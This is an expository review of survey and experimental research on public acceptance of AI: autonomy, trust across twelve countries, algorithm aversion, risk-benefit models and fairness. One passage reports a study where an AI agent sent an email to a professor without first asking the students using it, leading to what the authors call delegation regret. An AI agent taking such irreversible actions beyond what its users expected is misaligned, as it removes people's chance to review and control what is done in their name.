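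Other researchers measure the user's sense of agency and the AI's autonomy separately. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), on household robots, uses six questions about the user's sense of agency, meaning how far she feels that her actions bring about the result. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), on software developers, ranks AI autonomy on five levels by who decides and who acts. At the second level the AI only makes suggestions, and at the fifth it decides and acts with minimal human involvement. The important step for the developer's control is from the third level to the fourth, where her approval becomes optional.

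### Three parts of a person's autonomy

A person's autonomy has at least three parts, and someone can have one without the others.

Some people may be free to choose whether to use a system at all, but a job applicant ranked by an AI tool is not, and neither is an employee whose firm has made a chatbot compulsory. *Identifying Factors of User Acceptance of a Drone-Based Medication Delivery* describes a questionnaire that approaches this freedom through people's motives, with 12 questions on why they use a technology. For AI agents, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked people to imagine that an AI could do a whole task, and then asked, "how much of the task would you want it to do?" The answers ran from "None" to "The entire amount". This measures how much people would like to hand over, but not whether they feel free to refuse.

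People who use an AI system may or may not keep control of the decision. *AI instructional agent improves student's perceived learner control and learning outcome* (2025) measures students' perceived control with statements such as "In this class, I am able to control the way I learn". In *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction*, An (2025) proposes asking older people separately whether they can direct a conversation with an AI agent and whether they can change its settings and responses to suit them.

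The third part of autonomy is acting on one's own reasons, without manipulation. Someone may freely choose to use a shopping assistant and approve every purchase, but want the purchases only because the assistant exploited her worries. Wheeler and colleagues come close to this part when they ask how far an agent might serve its provider's business goals instead of the respondent's needs. No questionnaire can measure this part well, because people who notice a manipulation are already partly protected from it, and the most successful manipulation would go unnoticed and leave the score unchanged.

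Many scales mix different parts of autonomy. A large survey by Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues (2026), in *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries*, includes the statement "The new technologies end up making me do things I don't want to do". Someone might agree because her employer makes her use an app, because her phone keeps changing what she types, or because she can't stop scrolling. Each of these problems lowers her score, but they need different remedies.

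### What self-determination theory predicts

The statement comes from a scale that applies the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's self-determination theory. The theory holds that everyone has three basic psychological needs: autonomy (acting and deciding by one's own will), competence (being effective at things that matter), and relatedness (having meaningful connections with others). People grow and stay motivated when their surroundings meet these needs, and do worse when their surroundings frustrate those needs.

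Autonomy in this sense means acting of one's own will, which can include having someone else do a task. A woman who gladly leaves her tax return to an accountant acts autonomously, while one who does it herself because her husband insists does not. Delegating to AI therefore reduces autonomy only when the person did not really want to delegate or could not take the task back.

The theory predicts acceptance in three steps. A feature of the technology, such as the option to set one's own goals, meets a need, which makes the activity more satisfying, and people then keep doing it. *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience* builds a model of technology use, METUX, on this idea. It draws on video game research finding that a game's features and story affect how well it meets the three needs, which in turn predicts enjoyment and continued play. In VAM's terms, autonomy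 should work as a benefit, much like enjoyment.

Jeno, Diseth and Grytnes (2021), in *Testing the METUX Model in Higher Education*, found some support for the model among 426 students who used digital learning tools. Students who felt more autonomy in operating a tool also felt more autonomy in the task they used it for, and those who felt more autonomy in the task found the tool more usable and rewarding. As with other one-off surveys, the effect may equally run the other way, with students feeling more autonomy because they liked the tool.

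### Trust in AI in twelve countries

Cvetkovic and colleagues tested the theory on a much larger scale. In autumn 2024 they surveyed adults aged 18 to 75 in twelve countries and kept the 11,259 who used at least one smart technology every day, such as a chatbot, a smartwatch or a robot vacuum cleaner. Respondents rated how much they trusted AI in general on a single scale from 1 to 7. For each country, the researchers then estimated how well autonomy, competence, relatedness, positive attitudes to AI and confidence in learning to use AI predicted the rating, holding social background and the use of AI at work constant.

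The table lists three of the path coefficients, ordered by the autonomy coefficient. The coefficients for relatedness and positive attitudes are statistically significant in every country. An asterisk marks the autonomy coefficients that are significant.

| Country | People in the model | Autonomy | Relatedness | Positive attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 340 | 0.24* | 0.33 | 0.23 |
| Poland | 506 | 0.11* | 0.40 | 0.21 |
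| Finland | 608 | 0.10* | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Germany | 504 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| United States | 1,269 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Portugal | 1,312 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 1,167 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Brazil | 1,267 | −0.02 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| France | 523 | −0.02 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Japan | 1,053 | −0.03 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Italy | 730 | −0.04 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| South Africa | 1,231 | −0.09* | 0.31 | 0.28 |

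In Ireland, respondents who felt one standard deviation more autonomy on average trusted AI about a third of a point more on the seven-point scale, while in South Africa they trusted it about 0.15 points less. Competence, the third need, was a significant predictor of trust only in South Africa, with a coefficient of 0.07.

The researchers also asked about trust in companies that develop AI and in social media companies, which brings the number of tests of autonomy to 36. Autonomy was significant in nine of them, twice with a negative sign, while relatedness was significant in all 36. Chance alone would produce about two significant results, so autonomy probably matters in some cases.

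Cvetkovic and colleagues suggest that Ireland's growing emphasis on self-expression may explain its result, and that South Africans may know AI more from media and leisure than from work. They warn against attributing a country's result to a single factor. That caution is justified, because a country with a significant coefficient may not differ from one without. Poland's coefficient of 0.11 and Germany's of 0.06, for example, come from about 500 people each, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

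The wording may also explain part of the contrast. The quoted relatedness statement is positive ("has helped me feel close and connected"), whereas the autonomy statement is negative. A tendency to agree with every statement would strengthen the link between relatedness and trust. The same tendency would weaken the link between autonomy and trust if the other autonomy statements are also negative, because agreeing with them lowers the autonomy score.

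The questions about needs also concerned new technologies in general, not AI. Someone who feels controlled by her smartwatch might still trust a translation program. The attitude questions, such as whether society will benefit from a future full of AI, are so close to trust that they may have hidden some of the effect of autonomy. The study is good evidence that feeling free in one's use of technology is not a universal predictor of trust in AI, but it does not show that people are indifferent to whether a particular system leaves them in control.

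### How much control people need

Experiments give clearer evidence on control, because researchers can vary it while keeping the rest of the system the same. These experiments started from algorithm aversion, people's tendency to avoid an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even when they make more themselves.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people in a university laboratory to predict how 20 real school pupils had scored on a maths test, with a bonus of up to $5 for accuracy. Participants could rely on a statistical model, and knew that its forecasts missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. In a group that had to choose between the model's unchanged forecasts and their own, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% in a group that could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% in a group that could overrule 10 of the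 20 forecasts. The groups with some control also predicted more accurately, because more of them used the model.

A second experiment, with 816 online participants, varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

| Permitted adjustment | Chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |

Participants valued being able to adjust the model's forecasts by up to 2 percentiles nearly as much as by up to 10, although an adjustment of 2 can remove at most about a ninth of the model's average error. Those limited to 2 percentiles changed the forecasts by only 1.33 on average. People evidently wanted some control but not necessarily much. In a third experiment, participants who had been able to adjust the forecasts were more satisfied with the process, thought better of the model and were more likely to choose it again.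 This preference may not be specific to machines, since people in a supplementary study also preferred another person's forecasts when they could modify them.

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals, and the result held up well. When the model was fixed, 51.1% of participants chose it, compared with 73.9% when they could adjust its predictions by up to 50 bicycles. Half of the participants also saw graphs of how the model used the weather and the time of day. The graphs had little effect compared with the ability to adjust predictions, as 63.9% of participants chose the model with them and 60.2% without.

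However, participants who could change the model's forecasts as much as they liked were less accurate than the model alone. Their average error was 100 bicycles, compared with about 80 for the model, so most would have done better to leave its forecasts unchanged. Participants who had to either accept the model's forecasts as they were or not use the model at all had an average error of 128, because so many of them chose not to use it.

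These experiments suggest that a provider could easily raise acceptance by adding a slider that hardly affects the result, which would increase perceived control far more than actual control. The findings apply to people who use a system and do not necessarily extend to those it makes decisions about. In the British experiment on visas and parking permits, giving officials a larger share of the decision did little for acceptance, but this gave applicants no control.

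Recommendations restrict people by deciding which options they see. In *Let me decide*, Newman, Haran and Fink asked 240 people to use a website to describe the holiday they wanted, and the website then showed them a varying number of recommended trips. People were more likely to accept a recommendation when they saw more trips. The researchers take this as a sign that autonomy matters. A simpler explanation is that a longer list is more likely to contain something suitable. If each trip independently has a 20% chance of appealing to someone, the chance that at least one of five appeals is 67%. To separate the two explanations, researchers could show everyone five trips but let only half of the participants choose among them.

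Newman and colleagues advise vendors that longer lists can make users more compliant. A longer list gives people more choice, but the vendor still decides what is on it.

### When an AI agent does the work

Control over an agent that can send messages or spend money matters much more than control over a forecast. Two studies from 2026 examined what people want to keep for themselves when an agent could save them the effort.

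In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates use OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. For each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting. Their wish to be asked averaged between 2.40 and 2.85 for finding a payment deadline, comparing internship offers, planning a schedule and checking an assignment before submission, but 4.65 for writing and sending an email to a professor. Trust averaged 3.10 on the email task and at least 3.80 on the others. All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking. One had explicitly told it to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review.

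The researchers call this delegation regret, meaning regret that an agent acted without permission rather than that it acted badly. They argue that the students were bothered because the email could not be taken back and somebody else would see it. Checking a graded assignment had the highest stakes but produced the lowest demand for approval, so high stakes alone did not have the same effect. But the email task differed from the others in several ways, and the students also rated it the least successful (3.70, compared with 4.30 or more), so some of the regret may have been ordinary dissatisfaction with the email. The email was also sent from a test account, so no student had to deal with a professor's reaction.

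Overall, the students thought the agent could save them time (4.30 out of 5) and wanted to approve its important actions (4.60). Fourteen of the 20 considered it more capable than an ordinary chatbot, and 18 considered it riskier.

Between April and July 2026, Wheeler and colleagues surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each respondent rated nine of 45 tasks, one from each area of life, on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 4 (complete automation). The average rating was 2.40 for travel, 2.37 for communication and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support.

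The researchers then estimated what predicted the answers, holding the other factors constant. A rating one point higher on a five-point scale changed the desired automation by these amounts:

| Rating | Change in desired automation |
|---|---|
| Trust in the AI agent | 0.473 |
| Wish for the AI to lead in a joint effort | 0.200 |
| Expected financial savings | 0.074 |
| Need for collaboration with the AI | 0.012 (not significant) |
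| Worry that life would become less fulfilling | −0.077 |

A one-point increase in expected savings raises the desire for automation almost exactly as much as a one-point increase in lost fulfilment lowers it. Trust has a much larger effect than either, but some respondents may have understood "trust the agent to do the task" and "want the agent to do the task" as almost the same question.

The researchers conclude from written answers that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and a human keeps the final say. "Autonomy" here means the machine's. One respondent wanted an agent to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". But only 8.8% of the 2,156 answers that the researchers could classify explicitly reserved approval or the final decision, while 48.0% asked the AI to carry out the task and 66.2% asked it to help. People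 may assume they will stay in charge, or may not think about it until an agent has already done something, such as sending an email.

### Why the effect of autonomy varies

Wheeler and colleagues describe an imaginary woman, Maya, who happily lets an agent rebook a flight, cancel a subscription and suggest a recipe. She hesitates when it offers to expand the notes in her therapy journal and negotiate her pay. The same person can find it a relief to give up control of some tasks and feel a loss when giving up control of others.

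The effect of AI on perceived autonomy also differs between people. For someone who loves cooking, an agent that plans the meals takes away part of the pleasure, so the lost control is a sacrifice. Someone who cooks only because his children have to eat would count the same agent as a benefit, because it frees his evenings and arguably gives him more control over his life. AI can also increase control directly. In the randomised trial of an AI instructor, students felt more in control of their learning than those with a human teacher, presumably because they could set their own pace.

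*You Shall Not Pass!* similarly predicts that software developers will grant AI less autonomy on tasks they value, identify with or have to answer for, and more autonomy on demanding tasks.

A useful system helps people do what they want to do, so hardly anyone would count more usefulness as a drawback, and the coefficient for usefulness has the same sign in almost every study. Autonomy, by contrast, has no fixed place among VAM's benefits or sacrifices, and an average can hide opposite effects. Suppose one standard deviation more control raises acceptance by 0.30 for 60% of the people in a survey and lowers it by 0.30 for the other 40%, perhaps because they find extra decisions a burden. The estimated coefficient will be about (0.6 × 0.30) − (0.4 × 0.30) = 0.06. A 90–10 split would give 0.24, and a 35–65 split −0.09. These match the coefficients for Germany, Ireland and South Africa in the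 table above. There is no evidence that such mixtures produced them, but a coefficient near zero can occur even when many people care strongly about control.

Inconsistent measurement makes the effect of autonomy even less stable. Researchers ask about usefulness in nearly the same words everywhere, but autonomy may mean freedom from an employer's pressure in one survey and the option to edit an output in another. MEAAM's large coefficients for autonomy don't resolve this because the model's figures are unreliable. To find a stable effect, researchers would have to specify the task and the aspect of autonomy they mean, and ask respondents whether they want to do that task themselves.

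### Do people give up control for convenience?

The evidence at first seems to strongly support the common claim that people say they want control but hand it over as soon as a product saves them time. Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which a majority of American adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, but respondents to their own survey wanted AI to do a lot or all of the task in 41% of cases. Among the 64 students who answered Pochampally and colleagues' recruitment survey, only 6% preferred to delegate fully, but all 20 who then tried the agent were willing to use it in some form.

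None of this shows people acting against their stated wishes. The Pew survey covered the general public, while Wheeler and colleagues recruited people with experience of AI, 62% of whom felt positive about it. Their respondents also did not see control and automation as opposites, since those who thought a task needed more collaboration wanted just as much automation as the others (coefficient 0.012). The students did not trade away their control either. They objected when they found out that the agent had no step for approving the email, and nine of the 20 said they would use it only for low-risk personal tasks.

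The forecasting experiments even suggest the opposite. In Dietvorst and colleagues' first study, 68% of the participants who could not adjust the model rejected it, and that group earned smaller bonuses than participants who had some control. Many people therefore gave up earnings for control, knowingly or not. Convenience did not affect their choice, however, because participants had to enter their own forecasts whichever option they chose.

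Cvetkovic and colleagues suggest that people may give up some autonomy because nobody could process every decision algorithms make for them in a day. That is plausible, but their survey did not measure overload. A proper test would ask people how much control they want over an agent, then let them use it for several weeks with approval requests switched on. If those who asked for the most control turned the requests off as quickly as everyone else, that would support the claim. If those people turned them off for calendar entries but kept them for emails and payments, they would only be saving their attention for the decisions that matter to them.

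## Whether risk and benefit explain the whole judgment

The experiments on fairness and control varied one or two features of a system at a time. Other researchers ask people about dozens of AI applications and look for the few perceptions that best predict their overall judgments. If risk and benefit predicted those judgments almost perfectly, fairness and autonomy would seem to add little to a model of acceptance. A German study comes close to that result, but in an American study with a similar design, risk and benefit left nearly a third of the variance unexplained.

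### Two predictors and 71 scenarios

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping public perception of artificial intelligence*, surveyed a representative sample of 1,100 people from the German population. Each respondent rated 15 scenarios about what AI might do or cause in the next ten years, drawn at random from a list of 71. The list includes AI that carries out medical diagnoses, destroys many jobs or becomes a member of the family. Respondents rated each scenario on six-point scales for how likely it was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative it was overall. The last question comes from VAM and measures perceived value.

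They converted the answers to a scale from −1 to +1, averaged them for each scenario, and fitted an equation to the 71 averages:

- perceived value = 0.012 − (0.490 × risk) + (0.672 × benefit) + (0.138 × risk × benefit)

The last term allows the weight of risk to depend on how beneficial a scenario is. Neither this term nor the constant of 0.012 differs significantly from zero. Risk and benefit explained 96.5% of the variance in perceived value. A scenario's perceived likelihood was not significantly related to its perceived value.

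If respondents give a scenario an average risk of 0.5 and an average benefit of 0.2, the equation gives a value of 0.012 − 0.245 + 0.134 + 0.014 = −0.085. People would see the scenario as slightly negative, although they think it is more useful than useless. Its benefit would have to rise to about 0.31 for the value to reach zero.

The equation also predicts value well for real scenarios. The 2024 preprint of the same title by Brauner, Glawe and colleagues lists the average ratings of all 71 scenarios. AI that decides on medical treatments was rated 0.46 for risk and 0.06 for benefit, which gives a predicted value of −0.17. The actual value was −0.15. For AI that decides on hiring, promotions and dismissals, the predicted value is −0.50 and the actual value was −0.46. Only 16 of the 71 scenarios had a positive value.

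Some of this excellent fit comes from the wording of the scenarios, because many of them already say whether the outcome is good or bad. "AI improves our health" had the highest value, and anyone who accepts the premise will naturally call it both useful and positive. "AI divides society" likewise invites negative answers to both questions. The two questions are also close in meaning, since it is hard to find a development useful without finding it positive. Across the scenarios, benefit and value correlated at 0.90.

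### Five qualities and 100 uses

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2026), in *Public acceptance of various ways to use and treat AI*, asked 589 Americans to judge things that people or organisations do with or to AI. The 100 uses range from thanking an AI assistant to letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Each respondent considered 12 of them and ticked which of five qualities applied: the use is risky, benefits someone, is dishonest, is unnatural, or reduces accountability. Respondents then rated how acceptable each use was on a seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral. A use's score for a quality is the share of its respondents who ticked that quality, from 0 to 1.

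The researchers predicted the average rating of each use from an equation fitted to the other 99. This method, leave-one-out cross-validation, keeps the quirks of the predicted case from inflating the equation's measured accuracy. The five qualities explained 91.4% of the variance in rated acceptability, while risk and benefit alone explained 69.6%. So dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability accounted for about 70% of the variance that risk and benefit left unexplained.

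The weights depend on who is using the AI. In the preprint, *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), the equation for 40 uses by organisations is:

- acceptability = 5.92 − (1.64 × risk) + (1.05 × benefit) − (2.27 × dishonesty) − (2.62 × unnaturalness) − (0.99 × reduced accountability)

Suppose half of the respondents think an employer's new AI system is risky and half think it benefits someone. One in ten calls it dishonest, one in five unnatural, and two in five say it reduces accountability. The predicted rating is 5.92 − 0.82 + 0.53 − 0.23 − 0.52 − 0.40, or about 4.5, slightly on the acceptable side. If it then emerges that the employer misled staff about the system, and the share calling it dishonest rises from one in ten to six in ten, the predicted rating drops to about 3.3.

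Benefit cannot make up for this loss, because even if every respondent ticked the box for benefit, the rating would rise only to about 3.9, still below neutral. As in VAM, no single factor in this equation can rule out acceptance, but with these weights, widespread suspicion of dishonesty nearly does. The benefit term was not statistically significant for organisations, perhaps because respondents ticked the box if the use benefited anyone, and an employer's gain may not impress people who identify with its staff.

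Benefit was the strongest predictor for the 40 personal uses, with a weight of 2.72, while reduced accountability had almost no weight (−0.11). Dishonesty mattered here too, though. About a fifth of respondents thought it risky to let AI answer social invitations automatically, and 56% saw a benefit. For using AI to make an online dating profile more attractive, the figures were similar, at 19% and 48%. But 84% called the dating profile dishonest, compared with 29% for the automatic replies, and it was rated 3.23, compared with 4.43 for the replies.

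### Worth and permissibility

| | Brauner and colleagues | Eriksson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,100 Germans | 589 Americans |
| What they judged | 71 things AI might do or cause | 100 ways people might use or treat AI |
| Main question | Is it positive or negative? | Is it acceptable? |
| Explained by risk and benefit | 96.5% | 69.6% |
| Explained by all five qualities | Not tested | 91.4% |

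Eriksson and colleagues attribute the difference to what people were judging. A person who touches up a dating profile may mislead whoever reads it, whereas a scenario such as "AI learns faster than humans" describes a development that nobody in particular is responsible for, so there is hardly anything in it to call dishonest.

The questions also differed, since asking whether a development would be positive is about its worth, while asking whether an action is acceptable is closer to asking whether people may do it. Someone could think an embellished profile would work well and do little harm but still consider it wrong, a combination VAM does not allow for.

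One of the German scenarios supports this explanation. "AI is misused by criminals" involves human wrongdoers, and people rated it −0.66, more negatively than the −0.53 the equation predicts from risk and benefit. A single scenario is weak evidence.

The format of the questions may also have contributed. The German respondents answered every question on the same kind of six-point scale, so someone with a generally good or bad feeling about AI could easily carry it from one answer to the next. The Americans ticked boxes for the qualities and used a scale only for acceptability, which makes this less likely. To find out which explanation matters more, researchers could ask the same people to rate both the worth and the acceptability of the same uses, and see whether dishonesty predicts one rating much better than the other.

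### Why averages are easy to predict

The 96.5% and 91.4% figures describe averages over many people. A single rating reflects what most people see in a use of AI, but also the respondent's own principles, experience and mood. Averaging over many respondents removes most of these personal differences, so R² measures only how well the equation predicts the average ratings.

In the American data, only 36.7% of the variance in single ratings came from differences between the uses. The rest came from people who rated the same use differently. Each use had about 70 raters. The formula for Cronbach's alpha, with raters in place of questions, gives the reliability of their average:

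- (70 × 0.367) / (1 + 69 × 0.367) = 0.98

Nearly all the variance in the averages reflects real differences between uses, but only 36.7% of the variance in single ratings does. Even a perfect prediction of every average would explain no more than that share, and the actual equation would explain roughly a third. A model that also used what each respondent ticked could do better, since people who disagree about whether a use is acceptable often disagree about whether it is risky or dishonest.

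In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) also averaged the same 1,100 German respondents' ratings by person instead of by scenario. This tested whether people who see more risk and less benefit in AI overall also see less value in it. Risk and benefit then explained 81.9% of the variance in perceived value. Each person's average contains only 15 ratings, compared with about 230 for each scenario, so it is noisier. The R² for a single judgment would presumably be lower still.

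Averages can also hide people who refuse to weigh benefits against harms. If 80 people rate a use 5 and 20 people rate it 1 because they think it unjust and would reject it whatever its benefits, the average is 4.2. Another use might also average 4.2 because almost everyone finds it mildly acceptable. An equation could predict both averages exactly, but a company that relied on it would not expect a fifth of its customers to object to the first use.

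R² also depends on how much the ratings vary between uses. The American ratings ran from 1.31 for an AI that decides on launching nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an assistant. If the average ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 and the predictions typically miss by 0.35 points, R² is 1 − 0.35²/1.2², or about 91%. If an employer applied the same equation to ten similar hiring tools whose ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.5, the same typical error would give an R² of 51%.

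### When approval shapes the ratings

People who already dislike a use of AI may choose whatever survey answers justify their view, just as people may call a tool fair because they like it.

Eriksson and colleagues tested this by dividing each use's raters into those who found it acceptable and those who found it unacceptable, excluding anyone who gave the middle answer. They calculated the share of each group that ticked each quality, then took the simple average of the two shares. Suppose that for two uses, 60% of opponents and 10% of supporters tick "dishonest". One use has nine opponents for every supporter, so its ordinary dishonesty score is 0.55. The other has nine supporters for every opponent, so its score is 0.15. Dishonesty then seems to predict acceptability, even though opponents see the two uses in the same way and so do supporters. The simple average is 0.35 for both uses,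 which removes the apparent prediction.

With scores calculated this way, the five qualities explained 46.6% of the variance in acceptability, about half as much as before. The researchers call this predictive power high and conclude that the original result was not just a product of people's general approval or disapproval. That conclusion is fair, since approval alone could not produce 46.6%. But the check doesn't show that approval produced the half that disappeared. Some people reject a use because they think it is dishonest, and the simple average removes this effect too because it ignores how many people hold that view.

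The adjusted scores are also noisier, which weakens any prediction. For example, the AI that decides on nuclear launches has an average rating of 1.31, so at most five of its 70 or so raters can have supported it. In these scores, the ticks of those few supporters count as much as everyone else's combined. The qualities therefore probably account for between 46.6% and 91.4% of the variance, a range that cannot be narrowed further with these data.

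The same check revealed a weakness in the benefit rating. Supporters and opponents largely agreed on which uses were riskier (a correlation of 0.69) and which reduced accountability more (0.66). They agreed less about dishonesty (0.59) and unnaturalness (0.55), and hardly at all about benefit (0.20). How much benefit people see in a use apparently depends a good deal on whether they already approve of it. This is a problem for VAM as well as for the German equation, in which benefit has the largest weight.

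### How experts weigh risk

If lay people's ratings of risk, benefit and value largely expressed one general feeling about AI, experts might separate the three better. Brauner and colleagues gave the same scenarios to 119 academic AI experts. In the table, averages are on a scale from −1 to +1, and the weights come from separate equations for the two groups, using one averaged score per person.

| | Experts | Public |
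|---|---|---|
| Average perceived risk | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| Average perceived benefit | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Average perceived value | −0.04 | −0.20 |
| Weight of risk | −0.195 | −0.361 |
| Weight of benefit | 0.623 | 0.703 |
| Variance explained | 54.7% | 81.9% |

Experts saw less risk and more benefit in AI than the public did, and perceived risk had less effect on their overall judgment. Benefit counted about three times as much as risk for experts, but only about twice as much for the public. The researchers suggest that people who are familiar with AI worry less about its risks. But the experts were also younger, with a median age of 36.5 compared with 51 for the public, and 93 of the 119 experts were men. Older members of the public saw more risk in AI, so age might account for some of the gap.

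The experts were not more optimistic than the public about every scenario. They gave "AI divides society" a value of −0.78, compared with −0.40 from the public. Each scenario had only about 25 expert raters, so the expert values for individual scenarios are rough.

Risk and benefit explained much less of the variance in the experts' judgments, leaving 45% to other factors and noise. The equation's constant was also negative for experts (−0.101), so an expert who was neutral about both risk and benefit would still be expected to judge AI slightly negatively. Something the survey did not ask about may have lowered their judgments.

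Experts also seem to have separated risk from benefit more than the public did. The two ratings correlated at −0.30 among experts and −0.64 among the public. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that quick ratings of short scenarios capture people's feelings more than careful thought. If so, the higher R² for the public may partly reflect lay people answering all three questions from a single feeling, and it isn't good evidence that the model describes them better.

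### The reasons people give

Asking people for their reasons is a more direct way to find out whether they weigh risks against benefits. In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked 197 people whether certain AI systems should be developed, why, and what would change their minds. Some people judged five systems that take over a job, such as a lawyer's or a primary school teacher's, and the others judged five that give health or diet advice.

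The researchers then used an AI model to sort the written answers. They distinguished cost-benefit reasons, which concern consequences such as saving time, from rule-based reasons, which concern whether something is right or wrong in itself. One participant wrote of an AI teacher that "a human touch is 100% necessary". On a sample of 100 answers, agreement between the model's labels and those of human annotators was almost perfect for these two types of reason, but only moderate for whether an answer mentioned fairness.

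Most answers contained cost-benefit reasons, including more than 90% of those about an IT support system and a nutrition planner, which 83% and 93% of participants supported developing. Rule-based reasons were most common for the AI teacher (30% of answers) and the AI lawyer (22%), which only 38% and 52% supported developing. With the other features of the answers held constant, people who gave a rule-based reason were about 24 percentage points less likely to support a system, and people who gave a cost-benefit reason were about 17 points more likely.

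The simplest interpretation is that some people reject certain uses on principle, whatever the benefit. But people who dislike an AI teacher may also cite a rule because they cannot name a specific harm, in which case the rule would result from the rejection. Hardly anyone said that nothing would change their mind, although the questionnaire asked for a condition that would. One participant who supported an AI lifestyle coach would turn against it if it "caused harm to even one person". That condition concerns consequences but works like a rule, so reasons based on consequences and reasons based on principle are not always easy to separate.

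People mentioned fairness in 74% of the answers about an AI that interviews people to determine whether they qualify for government support, and in 62% of those about the AI lawyer. In both cases, fairness came up more often than care for other people's wellbeing, the most common moral concern overall. People who mentioned fairness were slightly more likely to support a system, by about 5 percentage points. One supporter of the AI interviewer thought it might be "less biased and therefore more fair" in its decisions. People can therefore see fairness as a benefit they hope for or as a reason to object.

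### Where fairness and autonomy might be hidden

Neither equation has a term for fairness or autonomy, yet people may have had both in mind when they rated risk, benefit, dishonesty or accountability. A high R² does not rule this out. Suppose that acceptability depends only on how risky and how unfair a use seems, in equal measure, and that risk and unfairness correlate at 0.8 across uses. An equation with only risk would explain 90% of the variance. It would also give risk nearly twice its true weight, because that weight would include most of the effect of unfairness.

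Eriksson and colleagues chose their five qualities by testing 12 moral considerations in a pilot survey of 120 people and keeping the five that best predicted acceptability. This is a sensible way to build a short questionnaire, but it can drop an important consideration that overlaps with one of those kept.

Fairness should matter most in uses where AI decides what people get or how they are treated. The table compares the actual ratings of five such uses with those predicted by entering each use's average scores into the equation for organisations.

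| What AI decides | Ticked "dishonest" | Ticked "reduces accountability" | Predicted rating | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal sentences, without human review | 39% | 62% | 1.83 | 1.85 |
| Asylum and immigration cases | 41% | 72% | 2.11 | 2.42 |
| Whom to hire, without human review | 27% | 68% | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| University admissions | 42% | 63% | 2.68 | 2.90 |
| Eligibility for government benefits | 21% | 60% | 4.06 | 3.59 |

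If people objected to unfairness in a way that the five qualities missed, they should have rated these uses lower than the equation predicted. They did so only for decisions on government benefits. The predictions for sentencing and hiring are almost exact, and people were more accepting of AI in asylum cases and university admissions than predicted. However, the researchers fitted the equation to the same uses, and with about 70 raters per use, differences of a few tenths of a point could be due to chance.

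The dishonesty scores may reflect concerns about fairness. Letting AI decide which students a university admits isn't obviously deceptive, but 42% of respondents called it dishonest. Only 11% said the same about AI that decides which patients in an emergency department need treatment first, although that also involves ranking people. Perhaps respondents who thought AI admissions would be unfair chose "dishonest" as the closest available description. Others may have associated AI at universities with cheating.

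The German survey also obscured people's concern about harm to others. Brauner and colleagues asked about risk to respondents themselves and risk to society, but left the societal ratings out of the analysis because the two correlated at 0.93. Apparently, people either didn't clearly distinguish the two or thought that what is bad for society would be bad for them too. The equation therefore can't show whether a development seems worse when other people bear its risks. One scenario, in which AI favours certain groups of people, directly concerns fairness. The value predicted from its risk and benefit ratings, −0.33, matched the actual value. So respondents could fully express their dislike of favouritism by rating it as risky and useless.

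People also seem to express worries about losing control as risk. When Brauner and colleagues asked what the regulation of AI should focus on, 45.3% of respondents chose human control and supervision, the most popular answer. Only 4.8% chose fairness and non-discrimination, but each person could name just one priority, so the others were not necessarily indifferent to fairness. The equation has no term for human control, yet it predicts a value of −0.45 for "AI can no longer be controlled by humans", close to the actual −0.46. However, human control over AI in general is different from a person's control over her own decisions, and the German scenarios provide less evidence about the latter.

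The American list includes several uses in which people hand their own choices to AI. The equation for personal uses has a constant of 3.90 and weights of −1.04 for risk, 2.72 for benefit, −1.16 for dishonesty, −1.59 for unnaturalness and −0.11 for reduced accountability. It predicts a rating of 2.63 for relying on AI to decide how to vote, and the actual rating was 2.11. For letting AI choose a thesis topic, the predicted rating is 3.42 and the actual rating was 2.99. People thus disapproved of both uses more than the five qualities predict, which is what we would expect if they also minded giving up the decision. But they were more accepting than predicted of relying on AI to choose a career (3.08 predicted, 3.29 actual) or decide which friends to keep (1.81 predicted, 2.21 actual). These ratings don't suggest that a loss of autonomy regularly lowers acceptability beyond what the five qualities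 capture.

Researchers could easily settle part of this question by repeating Eriksson and colleagues' survey with two more boxes, "it is unfair to someone" and "it takes away a decision that people should make themselves", shown to a random half of the respondents. If far fewer people in that half called AI admissions dishonest, the original dishonesty score must have included some objections to unfairness.

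## Which values weigh most, and for whom

Eriksson and colleagues inferred how much benefit and dishonesty count from how people judged 100 uses of AI. Surveys on ethical values in AI use both this method and direct questions about how much each value matters to people, and the results often differ.

### Stated importance and inferred weights

Suppose researchers ask job applicants to rate the importance of four features of the ranking tool from 1 to 5. The averages are 4.7 for accuracy, 4.6 for equal treatment, 4.5 for privacy and 4.3 for explanations. All four look essential, because applicants can call explanations very important without giving up any accuracy, and few people like to admit that they don't care about equal treatment.

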